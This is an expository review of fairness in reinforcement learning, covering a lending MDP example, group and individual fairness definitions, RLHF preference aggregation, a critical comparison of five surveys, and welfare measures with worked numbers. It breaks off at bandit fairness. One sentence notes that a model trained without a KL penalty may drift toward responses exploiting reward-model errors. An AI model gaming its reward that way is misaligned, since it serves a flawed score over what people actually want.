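# Fairness in Reinforcement Learning: What the Surveys Cover and Which Gaps Remain

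## Reinforcement learning and the fairness questions it raises

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. In supervised learning, the method behind most classifiers, a system learns from examples labeled with the right answer. An RL system has no such labels, so it adjusts its behavior based on the results of its actions. Engineers have applied RL to traffic lights, wireless networks, recommendations on shopping and video sites, and chatbot training.

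Research on fairness in machine learning first focused on one-off decisions, such as whether to admit a student or grant a loan. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016) began the study of fairness in settings where an algorithm's choices can change the state of the world and therefore future rewards. A survey with the same main title by Reuel and Ma (2024) still described understanding of the subject as at an early stage.

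### A lender that learns

Take a lender that decides every month on applicants from two groups, one of which has borrowed little in the past. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, modelled lending of this kind as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of RL. An MDP has four main parts:

- The **state** is what the lender knows when it decides: the applicant's group and credit record. Wen and colleagues write the record as two numbers, α and β, roughly a tally of good and bad outcomes, so that the estimated chance of repayment is α/(α+β).
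- The **actions** are to offer the loan or refuse it.
- The **transition probabilities** govern how the state changes. A repaid loan adds one to α and a default adds one to β. A refusal can also add something to β, since the applicant may turn to dearer credit and become less able to repay.
- The **reward** is the lender's profit: the interest if the applicant repays, minus the sum lent if not.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the present state must include anything from the past that matters.

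A policy is the rule by which the learner (often called the agent) chooses an action in each state. It can be a fixed rule or a set of probabilities. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. That sum is the return, and most work discounts the later rewards in it:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

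Here $r_t$ is the reward in month $t$, and the discount factor γ usually lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a profit of 100 earned 12 months from now counts for about 28 today.

The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. An action with a lower immediate reward can have a higher Q-value. Suppose a loan of 100 earns 30 in interest if repaid, and an applicant has α = 3 and β = 1, which gives an estimated 75% chance of repaying. Lending loses 2.5 on average this month (0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 100), so a lender that cares only about this month refuses. But if the applicant repays, the estimate rises to 80% and next month's loan earns 4 on average. If the applicant defaults, the lender stops lending to them. Over two months, with γ = 0.9, the Q-value of lending is −2.5 + 0.9 × 0.75 × 4 = 0.2. The Q-value of refusing is 0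 if a refusal leaves the applicant's record unchanged, so lending is the better choice.

A second applicant has the same 75% chance of repaying but a long record, with α = 30 and β = 10. One more repayment would barely change the estimate, so next month's loan would still lose money, and the Q-value of lending is −2.5. The best policy therefore lends to the first applicant and refuses the second, although both are equally likely to repay, because lending to the second would provide almost no new information.

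Lending in order to find out is exploration. Lending to people the lender already knows to be good payers is exploitation, and a learner needs both. The usual measure of how well it balances them is regret, the reward it loses, compared with the best policy, while it is still learning. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, write the gap for a lender's current policy π as

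$$\mathcal{R}(\pi) = r(\pi^*) - r(\pi),$$

where $r$ is expected utility and π* is the best policy available. Adding up this gap month by month gives the total cost of learning. Low regret is no guarantee of fairness: it is easy, as Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning*, point out, to build a learner with the best possible regret that performs unacceptably on any fairness requirement.

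Much of the theory uses a simpler model than the MDP, called a bandit, which has no changing state. The learner repeatedly picks one of several options of unknown value, called "arms" because the name "bandit" comes from slot machines. In a bandit version of the lending example, the lender has one loan to give each month, chooses which group gets it, and gradually learns which group repays more often. In a contextual bandit, the lender also sees the applicant's file first. Neither version models how this month's decision affects next month's applicants. In *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023) consider the fairness results for bandits encouraging but hard to extend to MDPs, where every action also changes the probabilities of what comes next.

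### Three notions from one-shot classification

Most definitions of fairness in RL are adapted from definitions for a single decision. For a loan decision, $D=1$ means the lender grants the loan, $A$ is the applicant's group (0 or 1), and $Y=1$ means the applicant would repay.

Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of both groups:

$$\Pr(D=1 \mid A=0) = \Pr(D=1 \mid A=1).$$

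Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed, requires the same approval rate among those who would repay:

$$\Pr(D=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) = \Pr(D=1 \mid A=1, Y=1).$$

Individual fairness, as Dwork and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, defined it, requires that two applicants' chances of approval differ by no more than the applicants themselves do:

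$$|\pi(x) - \pi(x')| \le d(x, x').$$

Here π(x) is the probability that applicant x receives a loan, and d measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much two applicants differ in ways relevant to the loan decision.

Each definition has a known weakness. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. This can happen without ill will when the lender has little data on one group. Parity also rules out a perfect predictor of repayment whenever the groups repay at different rates. Equal opportunity permits the perfect predictor, but checking it requires knowing who would have repaid. Individual fairness depends entirely on d, and a suitable d can be hard to find. For instance, whether the two applicants with a 75% chance are "similar" depends on whether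 the length of a credit record should count.

### What a sequence of decisions adds

An RL decision changes later states. If the lender approves equal shares of both groups this month, that doesn't guarantee equal shares next year, because the loans and refusals change people's records. Fairness rules that ignore such feedback can even harm the group they are meant to protect. Wen and colleagues therefore apply demographic parity to the whole discounted stream of outcomes. They also measure the bank's profit separately from the applicant's benefit, which in their example is 1 for every loan offered. Classification work usually doesn't need this second measure, but in RL a policy can maximize the bank's profit while benefiting the two groups unequally.

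Reinforcement learning also requires the learner to experiment on people. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Lee and colleagues warn against assuming that all of them would have defaulted, an assumption that most harms groups the bank has seldom lent to. The bank has little data on these groups, so its predictions about them are uncertain, which can lead to further refusals. The missing outcomes also affect equal opportunity, since the lender's own records contain no value of $Y$ for anyone it refused. To learn these outcomes, it must lend to some people it would otherwise refuse.

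Lee and colleagues describe one rule that gives the applicant the benefit of the doubt. The lender approves whenever $\hat p + \Delta$ exceeds its threshold, where $\hat p$ is the estimated chance of repayment and $\Delta$ is the margin of uncertainty around it. They distinguish this from affirmative action because the adjustment depends on uncertainty, not group membership. That describes the rule accurately, but its effects may be much like those of affirmative action when members of some groups tend to have thin records, which is the case that motivates the rule.

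Exploration also brings chance into decisions that people expect to rest on reasons. A randomising lender may give two near-identical applicants different answers, and Lee and colleagues think this could in some circumstances breach European non-discrimination law. They see the greatest difficulty where decisions have a high impact, where the treatment of individuals is crucial, and where a system makes only a few decisions in a limited time. An earlier study by Kilbertus and co-workers, which they cite, illustrates the last problem, since its randomised policies did not overtake the fixed one until the fiftieth step. If each step took a month, that would be more than four years, and applicants in that period would be disadvantaged by a policy that mostly benefits later ones. Never exploring is not safe either, because a lender can then keep refusing good payers indefinitely without producing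 any evidence of its mistake.

### Several learners in one environment

In multi-agent RL, several agents learn in the same environment at once. If a second lender opens in the town, each lender's loans change the records of applicants the other will see. Each lender's best policy also depends on what the other is doing, which keeps changing as the other learns. Agents may compete, as the lenders do, or cooperate, as traffic-light controllers do when they coordinate to keep a whole district moving. Fairness becomes harder to attribute to any one agent. A common measure is how far the agents' earnings spread around their average. Reuel and Ma note that this spread depends on the joint policy of all the agents, so no single agent can optimise it alone. Researchers often work around this by penalising each agent, within its own reward, for earning much more or much less than the average.

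### Learning the reward from people

The lender's reward is easy to write down because it is money, but nobody has a comparable formula for a good chatbot answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the reward from people's judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which starts from a language model already trained to imitate good human-written answers.

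First, developers collect comparisons from annotators, who see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. This is often much easier than writing an ideal answer.

Next, developers fit a reward model, which gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\Pr(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

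where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that an annotator prefers either response, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Only differences matter, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Fitting consists of finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

Last, RL adjusts the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

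$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, averaged like the reward over prompts, and τ sets how heavily it weighs. Without it the model may drift towards responses that exploit errors in the reward model. The policy that solves this problem has a simple form:

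$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

Each response's starting probability is scaled up or down by its score, so a kind of answer that the starting model almost never gives will stay rare unless its score is very high.

The Bradley-Terry step in this form assumes that all annotators share one underlying scale of preference. If 60 out of 100 prefer the shorter of two answers, the fitted lead is about 0.4 points, whether all 100 leaned slightly towards brevity or 60 firmly wanted it and 40 firmly did not. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring such differences can bias the reward estimate and leave the policy poorly matched to the people it is for. They also note that many RLHF methods treat the task as a contextual bandit, with prompts independent of one another. These methods therefore don't model how an answer affects later prompts, which is the counterpart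 of the lender's effect on credit records.

### To whom fairness may be owed

Fairness can be owed to quite different parties. The most familiar are the people a decision is about, such as loan applicants, job candidates and patients. Gajane and colleagues use the term "societal fairness" when the aim is to keep people from faring worse because of their race, gender or age. According to Nashed and colleagues, most formal work on fairness represents only these people and leaves out others the decision affects, such as the business owner who is hiring or the dependents of someone up for parole.

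Users who share a resource, such as drivers at a junction or households streaming video over one connection, are a second party. The concern is usually that nobody is left with little or no service, whatever group they belong to.

In multi-agent work, fairness often concerns how the learning agents themselves are treated, each of which receives its own reward. Rewards can be fair among the agents even when their decisions are unfair to others. For example, two lenders could earn identical profits while both refuse loans to the same group.

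In some studies, a single agent balances competing objectives, and the balance is scored with a welfare function, a formula that combines several returns into one number. These objectives may not represent anyone with a claim to fair treatment. Reuel and Ma contrast two such studies that share the same principles of fairness, although one distributes reward across objectives and the other across users. A result about fairness across objectives is a result about people only if each objective represents someone's interests.

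In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fairness also depends on the people who give the feedback. Reuel and Ma divide the topic into three questions: whether the annotators represent a broad enough range of backgrounds and ethical views, how to combine their preferences fairly when they differ, and whether the finished model pursues a fairness objective alongside its main one. In 2024, they judged all three understudied.

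## What the surveys cover and which gaps they name

Five surveys from 2020 to 2024 address the questions above. They define the subject differently, so a study can be central to one survey and missing from another. A topic can also look like a gap when a survey's authors did not come across the work on it.

### How the surveys sort the research

Zhang and Liu (2020), in *Fairness in Learning-Based Sequential Decision Algorithms*, reviewed algorithms that make a series of predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will reoffend. They sorted the studies by whether decisions change the population that later data come from. In twelve of the studies they list, decisions do not change the population. The task in these studies is to learn a good rule quickly from partial information, and fairness is treated mainly as something that reduces performance. This group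 includes most of the bandit research, along with work on combining the advice of several experts and on allocating police patrols. In the other ten studies, decisions do change the population, and most of these studies trace the effects of a fairness rule over two or more stages. Zhang and Liu class only two of the ten as problems of learning a near-optimal rule quickly, which is the usual aim of RL.

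The division is not clean, because decisions can affect future data even when they leave the population unchanged. Zhang and Liu reason that they cannot, but the policing study in their first group is about such an effect. Patrols in that model do not change how much crime an area has, but they change how much of it the police record. An algorithm that follows the records can end up sending every officer to one area, even if crime rates are similar everywhere. Missing repayment records for refused applicants distort a lender's data in the same way.

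Gajane and colleagues limit their survey to RL but cover more than the fair treatment of people. They include "non-societal" fairness, which means meeting a set constraint when sharing out something like bandwidth or road space. They sort the theory by whether one agent learns or several, whether a study accounts for long-term effects, and whether the learner can experiment or must work from stored data. Of the seventeen results in their table of performance guarantees, fifteen are for bandits and only two are for MDPs, so few of the guarantees cover decisions with lasting effects.

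Nashed and colleagues compared two research communities that had developed largely separately. Fairness researchers mostly study predictions and ask whether failures fall evenly on different groups. Researchers in "ethical decision making" study planning systems, usually MDPs, and ask whether each action obeys a rule, often one from moral philosophy. The paper's example is a power company that must sometimes cut off a neighborhood when demand exceeds supply. A fairness researcher would check whether outages hit neighborhoods of one demographic more often. A planning researcher would specify when each cut is permissible. Neither check can replace the other, because outages could be even across groups while the company still cuts off homes that have no backup power. The company could also follow its rule and still cut off the same group most often because the local grid there is in poor repair.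 The paper compares methods more than it catalogues work, and it covers bandits in a single paragraph.

Reuel and Ma catalogue eight families of fairness definitions, then cover areas of application, methods for one agent and for several, and trade-offs. The applications range from wireless scheduling and drone control to robots that serve people in airports. They observe that most definitions come from a single application, that some exclude each other, and that researchers often pick one without much justification. The eight families don't include demographic parity or equal opportunity. The closest is a measure for service robots that compares how the robot treats people inside and outside a group. The survey also doesn't cite Wen and colleagues' lending model. It is therefore a good guide to fair sharing among users or agents, but a poor guide to disparities between the groups of people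 a system makes decisions about.

*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) covers any setting, not only RL, in which fairness has to last beyond one decision. Examples are hiring in several stages, data that drift for outside reasons, and predictions that change the behavior they predict. RL is one of the four modelling approaches it sets out, along with urn models of self-reinforcing advantage, models with a single round of feedback, and causal models. It includes definitions of fairness from outside RL, such as those that compare how much effort members of different groups need to turn a refusal into an approval, but leaves out multi-agent RL and the work on communication networks. The reference lists of the two 2024 surveys share only seven studies of learning algorithms and four earlier surveys, and neither survey cites the other.

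*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), which deals with decision-makers who see outcomes only for the people they accept, cites Gohar and colleagues for a comprehensive review. Research on whose preferences a language model should follow has its own surveys, under the name "pluralistic alignment", which means fitting a model to people whose values differ. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a comprehensive survey of that field and a 2026 roadmap by Poole-Dayan and co-workers.

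*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) briefly reviews fairness in multi-agent learning, separating cooperative settings from mixed-motive ones, where the agents' interests partly conflict. It also mentions a difference in measurement that makes its results hard to compare with those of an earlier study. That study found greater fairness when it counted gifts between agents as income, while the 2025 paper counts only what each agent earns itself.

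### Which gaps recur

Zhang and Liu had already pointed out that most studies measured only the immediate effect of a fairness rule, the problem behind many of the later lists of gaps. The table lists what the four later surveys describe as unfinished. A dash means that the survey does not list the problem.

| Open problem | Gajane and colleagues | Nashed and colleagues | Reuel and Ma | Gohar and colleagues |
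|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of definition | Group or individual fairness; little use of social science | Whether fairness is the right standard at all | Definitions for use across domains, or a method for choosing one | Carrying findings from one application to others |
| Evidence from real use | Practice lags theory on societal fairness; cold start | Harm from deployed systems; how to audit them | More applications, especially high-stakes ones | Complex real-world dynamics; missing demographic data |
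| Explainability | Opaque deep RL | Little work on explaining sequences of decisions | – | Explanations that help people qualify later |
| Cost of fairness | Trade-offs mostly unexamined; missing lower bounds | – | Trade-off with performance | Long-term trade-off; no benchmarks |
| Fairness over time | Research at an early stage | – | Fairness throughout a run | Tension between short-term and long-term fairness |
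| People in several groups at once | Parity on single attributes can hide unfairness | – | – | Intersecting identities |
| Language models | – | – | Who gives feedback, how to combine it, whether the model is fair | Bias over a long conversation |
| Existing social bias | No outside supervisor to correct it | States and rewards that carry it indirectly | – | – |
| Other | – | Undocumented design choices; little involvement of those affected | Adversarial settings | Fit with policy and regulation |

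All four surveys discuss the choice of fairness definition and the shortage of evidence from real use. Gajane and colleagues see weaknesses in both group and individual definitions. A lender that equalizes approval rates by race, and separately by gender, may still refuse Black women unusually often, and checking every combination of attributes can produce more groups than the data will support. Individual fairness requires choosing which features make people similar, which is already a moral judgement about what is fair. Gajane and colleagues want researchers to consult existing social-science surveys of where discrimination occurs. In the United States, for example, women make up 57% of college students but 26% of full professors and 23% of university presidents, a disparity that equalizing college admissions would not address.

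Reuel and Ma ask for either one definition that works across domains or a structured way to choose among existing ones. They expect that researchers will never agree on a general definition, which leaves the second option. Some algorithms would make it easier to compare definitions. For example, a multi-agent method by Zimmer and co-workers accepts a wide range of welfare functions, so a developer could train it under several definitions and compare the results. This would show the trade-offs of each definition in a given setting, but the developer would still need the kind of evidence Gajane and colleagues have in mind to learn which definition the people affected would accept.

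The surveys call for more evidence. Gajane and colleagues found that concern about discrimination motivates most of the theory, but that practical work on it lags behind. They also point to the "cold start", the poor initial performance of some RL systems, which might keep fair RL out of critical domains. Nashed and colleagues knew of no rigorous empirical research on what harm deployed sequential systems cause or whom they harm. Researchers can test a classifier on stored data, but a policy that is optimal in its own model can be harmful outside it, and the flaw may appear only once the system acts. A full evaluation therefore requires deployment, which exposes people to the harm it is supposed to detect. Simulation reduces the danger but misses some failures that occur only in the real world. Outsiders also need access to the system: to audit a self-driving car's decisions, they need the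 car and all of its software.

Reuel and Ma's proposal for further applications is one of their weaker suggestions. They call for research in high-stakes settings, but their examples are routing, traffic lights and cloud computing, and they had already reviewed several studies of traffic lights earlier in the survey.

Three of the surveys discuss explainability, but they differ on who needs the explanations. Gajane and colleagues focus on policymakers and others who will not trust a system they cannot inspect. In deep RL, a neural network chooses the actions, so it is hard to tell which inputs drive a decision. Their survey reviews remedies that include policies written in a readable programming language and simple decision trees that imitate the network's Q-values. Gohar and colleagues focus more on people the system has refused, who need to know what to change before they apply again. This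 makes explanation part of long-term fairness, since an applicant who understands a refusal has a better chance of reversing it. Nashed and colleagues consider users and auditors who might correct the system.

The surveys disagree about whether fairness must reduce performance. Reuel and Ma write that any fair solution will perform worse than an unconstrained one. Gajane and colleagues say that the theory of fair RL has mostly not examined this question, and they cite an empirical study as evidence against the assumption of a noticeable loss. Reuel and Ma's claim is too strong, because a constraint may leave the best achievable reward unchanged, though it can never raise it. For example, Jabbari and colleagues' rule forbids favoring an action with a lower Q-value. Some optimal policy always satisfies this rule, but the rule increases the time a learner needs to find it.

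An upper bound guarantees that an algorithm loses at most a certain amount of reward while it learns. Gajane and colleagues found that almost none of the papers they reviewed also prove a lower bound, the minimum that every algorithm must lose under the same conditions. Without a lower bound, nobody can tell whether fairness makes the loss unavoidable or whether a better algorithm would avoid it.

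Reuel and Ma, like Gohar and colleagues, ask how fairness at each step relates to fairness over a whole run, but the two surveys describe existing research in opposite ways. Reuel and Ma say researchers have often treated fairness as a goal for the final time step, while Gohar and colleagues say researchers typically optimize the learner at each step. Each description probably fits the studies its authors read. The question matters either way, because a lender could equalize two groups' total loans over ten years by favoring one group for the first five and the other for the next five, which would not help an applicant refused in year two.

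Reuel and Ma raise three questions about RLHF and cite a conceptual study of how it may influence society, a theoretical paper by Zhong and co-workers on learning from several parties with different preferences, and MaxMin-RLHF. This last method fits several reward models to people with different preferences, then trains the language model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. Both technical papers deal with combining preferences, and neither addresses how annotators are recruited. Reuel and Ma asked for tests of MaxMin-RLHF on real rather than synthetic preferences, for other welfare functions, and for methods that keep learning as feedback comes in. Gohar and colleagues add that users steer a chatbot over several turns, so checking single answers can miss a bias that builds up during the conversation.

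Gajane and colleagues argue that bias that already exists in society is harder to correct in RL than in supervised learning, because an RL system learns from its own experience without a knowledgeable supervisor. Nashed and colleagues trace part of the problem to the design of the model. Its designers decide what the state includes and what counts as reward, but publications seldom explain these choices. If a power company's model has no variable for backup generators, its policy cannot distinguish a neighborhood that has them from one that does not. Adding variables requires more computation, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Leaving out race does not guarantee fairness, since other variables may act as proxies for it. This problem is familiar from classifiers, but Nashed and colleagues found little research on whether it also occurs in sequential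 models.

### How reliable the surveys are

Only Gohar and colleagues explain how they looked for papers. They began with five papers, used them to choose four search phrases, including "long-term fairness" and "sequential fairness", searched the proceedings of major conferences, and followed citations in both directions. They give no dates for the search, no count of papers screened and no detailed rule for excluding papers, so nobody could repeat it exactly. "Reinforcement learning" was not one of the phrases, so the search could easily have missed studies of fair RL that used none of the four. This may be one reason their survey includes so little of Reuel and Ma's material.

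The surveys by Gajane and colleagues, Nashed and colleagues, and Reuel and Ma do not describe a literature search in their main texts, so when Reuel and Ma call a topic understudied, readers cannot tell whether few papers exist or whether they found only a few. This is a practical worry, because their survey omits a paper by Wen and colleagues that both Gajane and colleagues and Gohar and colleagues discuss. The two 2024 surveys draw on largely different papers, which makes their agreement better evidence. The question about fairness over time that appears in both therefore deserves more weight than either list of gaps alone.

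The surveys also misdescribe some of the works they cover, including each other. Reuel and Ma write that Zhang and Liu did not consider bandits, but the 2020 version of that survey has a section on them, with regret bounds. Gajane and colleagues present long-term fairness as an addition to what Zhang and Liu covered, but one of the two main parts of the earlier survey is about decisions that change the population. That part already describes two of the studies that Gajane and colleagues use to introduce the topic. Reuel and Ma also classify a study of optical networks as being about road traffic, perhaps because its title contains the word "traffic".

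Gohar and colleagues' description of Jabbari and colleagues' paper, which began the field, is a more serious case. They write that the state is the distribution of individuals and the action is a decision model, which receives one score for its errors and another for its violations of fairness. The aim, they write, is to maximize total reward while keeping total fairness above a threshold. Jabbari and colleagues' paper contains no such scores. It uses a finite set of abstract states and actions, and its fairness rule applies to every choice the learner makes.

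The description partly fits Jabbari and colleagues' paper, since their hiring example includes the applicant pool in the state and they let an action stand for a policy as well as a single choice. But it fits a 2023 paper by Yin and co-workers better. According to *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, the states in Yin's paper are the joint distribution of the population. Gohar and colleagues discuss Yin's paper in the next paragraph, so they may have confused the two. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the survey, because a limit on total unfairness allows a learner to treat some people unfairly now and make up for it later, which Jabbari and colleagues' rule does not allow.

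Reuel and Ma make a smaller mistake about the same paper. Jabbari and colleagues proved that a learner can reach near-optimal results much faster if the fairness rule lets it favor an action that is only slightly worse than another. Letting it choose a much worse action slightly more often does not help, but Reuel and Ma credit the gain in speed to this looser rule about probabilities.

Gohar and colleagues' summary table conflicts with their text in places. The table lists a bandit study by Patil and co-workers under equality of returns, but the text describes a minimum share of choices for each arm. The table also marks a 2018 lending study as one where decisions do not affect the dynamics, but the text describes it as an analysis of how loans affect borrowers' later credit scores.

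Gajane and colleagues' section on "real-world implementations" includes methods tested on past records or in simulation, though they describe the methods in the section as deployed in the real world. One hiring study, as they openly report, tested its algorithm on the records of 88,666 job applications to a large company. Such a test can estimate whom an algorithm would have selected, but it cannot show how applicants and recruiters would respond once the algorithm was in use. Another entry, on congestion control in computer networks, rests on a simulation. Gajane and colleagues conclude that practice lags behind theory on societal fairness, and the lag is wider than their section suggests when the hiring study is counted as a test on records.

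## How the studies define and measure fairness

The complaint that researchers pick fairness definitions without much justification matters because the definitions can disagree, even in a very small case. Suppose three users share a service and a developer can choose from three policies. Policy P gives the users returns of 4, 4 and 4, policy Q gives 5, 5 and 20, and policy R gives 3, 12 and 18. In the formulas below, $u_i$ is the expected return of user $i$ and $n$ is the number of users.

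### Measures of how returns are shared

**Total return**, $\sum_i u_i$, is the usual objective when one system serves many users. R has the highest total, 33. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) objects that a policy can reach the best total by sacrificing some users, as R does with the first user.

**Max-min fairness** maximizes what the worst-off user gets, $\min_i u_i$. Q is best by this measure because every user gets at least 5. But a policy that gave all three users 5 would score the same, since the third user's extra 15 under Q doesn't change the minimum.

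The **generalized Gini welfare function** sorts the returns from lowest to highest, written $u_{(1)} \le \dots \le u_{(n)}$, and gives the lower ones more weight:

$$\mathrm{GGF}_w(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, u_{(i)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n > 0.$$

The weights add up to 1. Putting nearly all the weight on $w_1$ gives max-min fairness, and making the weights nearly equal gives total return. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, R scores 8.5 and Q scores 7.5. Q is better whenever the middle weight is below 2/9, regardless of the other two weights.

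**Alpha-fairness** comes from computer networking. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) traces it to work by Mo and Walrand in 2000 on network congestion. The developer maximizes the sum of $U_\alpha(u_i)$ over all users, where

$$U_\alpha(u) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{u^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} & \text{if } \alpha \ne 1, \\[2mm] \log u & \text{if } \alpha = 1. \end{cases}$$

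The parameter α sets how fast extra reward loses value as a user gets more of it. A small gain for a user who has 5 counts $4^\alpha$ times as much as the same gain for a user who has 20. At α = 0 the two gains count equally, so the objective is total return. *On the Aloha throughput-fairness tradeoff* (2016) describes this case as having no diminishing returns. As α goes to infinity, the objective becomes max-min fairness, where only the worst-off user matters. In the example, R is best up to an α of about 1.7, and Q is best above that.

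Setting α = 1 gives **proportional fairness**, which maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the returns. This is the same as maximizing their product, so only proportional changes matter. Moving from Q to R multiplies the users' returns by 0.6, 2.4 and 0.9. The product of these factors is about 1.3, so R is better. Economists call the product of the returns Nash welfare, after John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining.

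A weighted version multiplies each user's logarithm by a weight. Reuel and Ma describe a recommender system that applies this version to the shares of successful recommendations going to different groups of items. Because the shares must add up to 1, the sum is highest when each group's share is proportional to its weight, so the choice of weights determines what counts as a fair division.

The **coefficient of variation** measures inequality, so a lower value is better. It divides the spread of the returns by their average $\bar u$:

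$$cv = \frac{1}{\bar u}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i - \bar u)^2}.$$

Under P everyone gets the same, and the coefficient is zero.

| Measure | P (4, 4, 4) | Q (5, 5, 20) | R (3, 12, 18) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 12 | 30 | 33 | R |
| Lowest return (max-min) | 4 | 5 | 3 | Q |
| Generalized Gini, weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 4 | 7.5 | 8.5 | R |
| Product (proportional fairness) | 64 | 500 | 648 | R |
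| Coefficient of variation (lower is better) | 0 | 0.87 | 0.69 | P |

Q is the best policy by max-min fairness and the worst by the coefficient of variation. This disagreement can distort published results, because studies sometimes train a system on one measure and report another. According to *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness*, researchers who maximize alpha-fairness use separate indices to judge how fair the outcome is. A common one is Jain's index, from *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, a 1984 paper on shared computer systems. Jain's index ranks policies in the same order as the coefficient of variation, so if a system trained on max-min fairness found Q, its policy would get the lowest score of the three.

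### Three principles and four axioms

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer require a fair solution to satisfy three principles:

- **Efficiency:** no other policy gives some users more without giving anyone less.
- **Impartiality:** users with identical characteristics receive similar treatment.
- **Equity:** moving some return from a better-off user to a worse-off one, by less than the gap between them, improves the outcome. Economists call this the Pigou-Dalton principle.

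Under Q, for instance, moving 5 from the third user to the first would produce (10, 5, 15), which counts as an improvement under equity. The total stays at 30, so total return fails this test. The generalized Gini function passes all three tests.

The coefficient of variation satisfies equity, since such a transfer narrows the spread without changing the average. It fails efficiency because P has the better coefficient even though every user is better off under Q. Returns of 0.1 for every user would score as well as P.

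Adding a term for performance does not always solve this. Reuel and Ma describe a multi-agent method by Jiang and Lu that rewards each agent with

$$\hat r_i = \frac{\bar u / c}{\epsilon + |u_i/\bar u - 1|},$$

where $c$ is the largest reward available in one step and ε is a small constant. The numerator rises with the average, and the denominator penalizes distance from it. If the figures in the example are average rewards and ε is 0.1, each user's reward is 40/c under P but at most 17/c under Q. All three would still "prefer" the policy that leaves them worse off.

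Mandal and Gan (2022), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, proposed four axioms, which narrow the choice much further:

- **Pareto optimality:** if one policy gives some users more and nobody less, it must score higher.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality:** the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio of each user's returns under them.
- **Anonymity:** exchanging the users' reward functions does not change the score.
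- **Continuity:** if one policy's score lies between those of two others, some mixture of those two has exactly the same score.

They proved that, when every state offers at least four actions, only the product of returns, or a measure that ranks policies in the same order, satisfies all four axioms. Max-min fairness fails the ratio axiom and also Pareto optimality, because a gain for anyone but the worst-off user leaves the score unchanged. Their table lists the generalized Gini function as satisfying Pareto optimality and failing only the ratio axiom. But it satisfies Pareto optimality only if every weight is positive, and their definition allows weights of zero. With all the weight on the lowest return, the function is the same as max-min fairness.

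The ratio axiom is therefore decisive, and it is the most disputable of the four. Suppose we record the first user's reward in units a tenth as large, so that 5 becomes 50 and 3 becomes 30. Nothing has changed for the users, but Q now has the higher total (75 against 60) and R the higher minimum (12 against 5). Both rankings have reversed, but R still has the higher product.

That is a strong argument for the product when the users' rewards have no common unit, such as satisfaction ratings that each person gives on a private scale. It is weak when the rewards share a unit, as two drivers' waiting times do, because a measure that ignores how the minutes compare throws away relevant information. The product also depends on where zero is set. If the first user's returns are all 2 lower, Q has the higher product, 300 against 216. In a bargaining problem, zero is what each party gets if talks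 fail, but an RL reward has no such zero unless the designer supplies one.

Mandal and Gan also proved that the policy with the highest product gives each user at least $1/n$ of what that user would get under the max-min policy, provided the max-min policy gives everyone something. No stronger guarantee is possible. The guaranteed share is a third for three users but only 1% for a hundred.

### Average returns or a single run

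The developer can also alternate between policies. Using R on three days out of four and Q on the fourth gives average returns of 3.5, 10.25 and 18.5. Their product is about 664, higher than for either policy alone. But the average of the daily products is 611, lower than the 648 from using R every day. Alternating therefore scores higher than using R every day only if the measure is applied to average returns rather than to each day separately.

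Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, recommend using average returns for a policy that runs many times and scoring each run separately when a single run matters. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, hold that only a measure based on average returns can properly guarantee fairness. That claim is too general. If two patients need one hospital bed, tossing a coin gives them equal average returns, but one of them still goes without. The coin toss may be the fairest procedure available, but a developer should still know that the measure does not show the unequal result.

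### Fairness among the arms of a bandit

In a bandit, the arms themselves may stand for people or groups, so several definitions concern how often the learner selects each arm.

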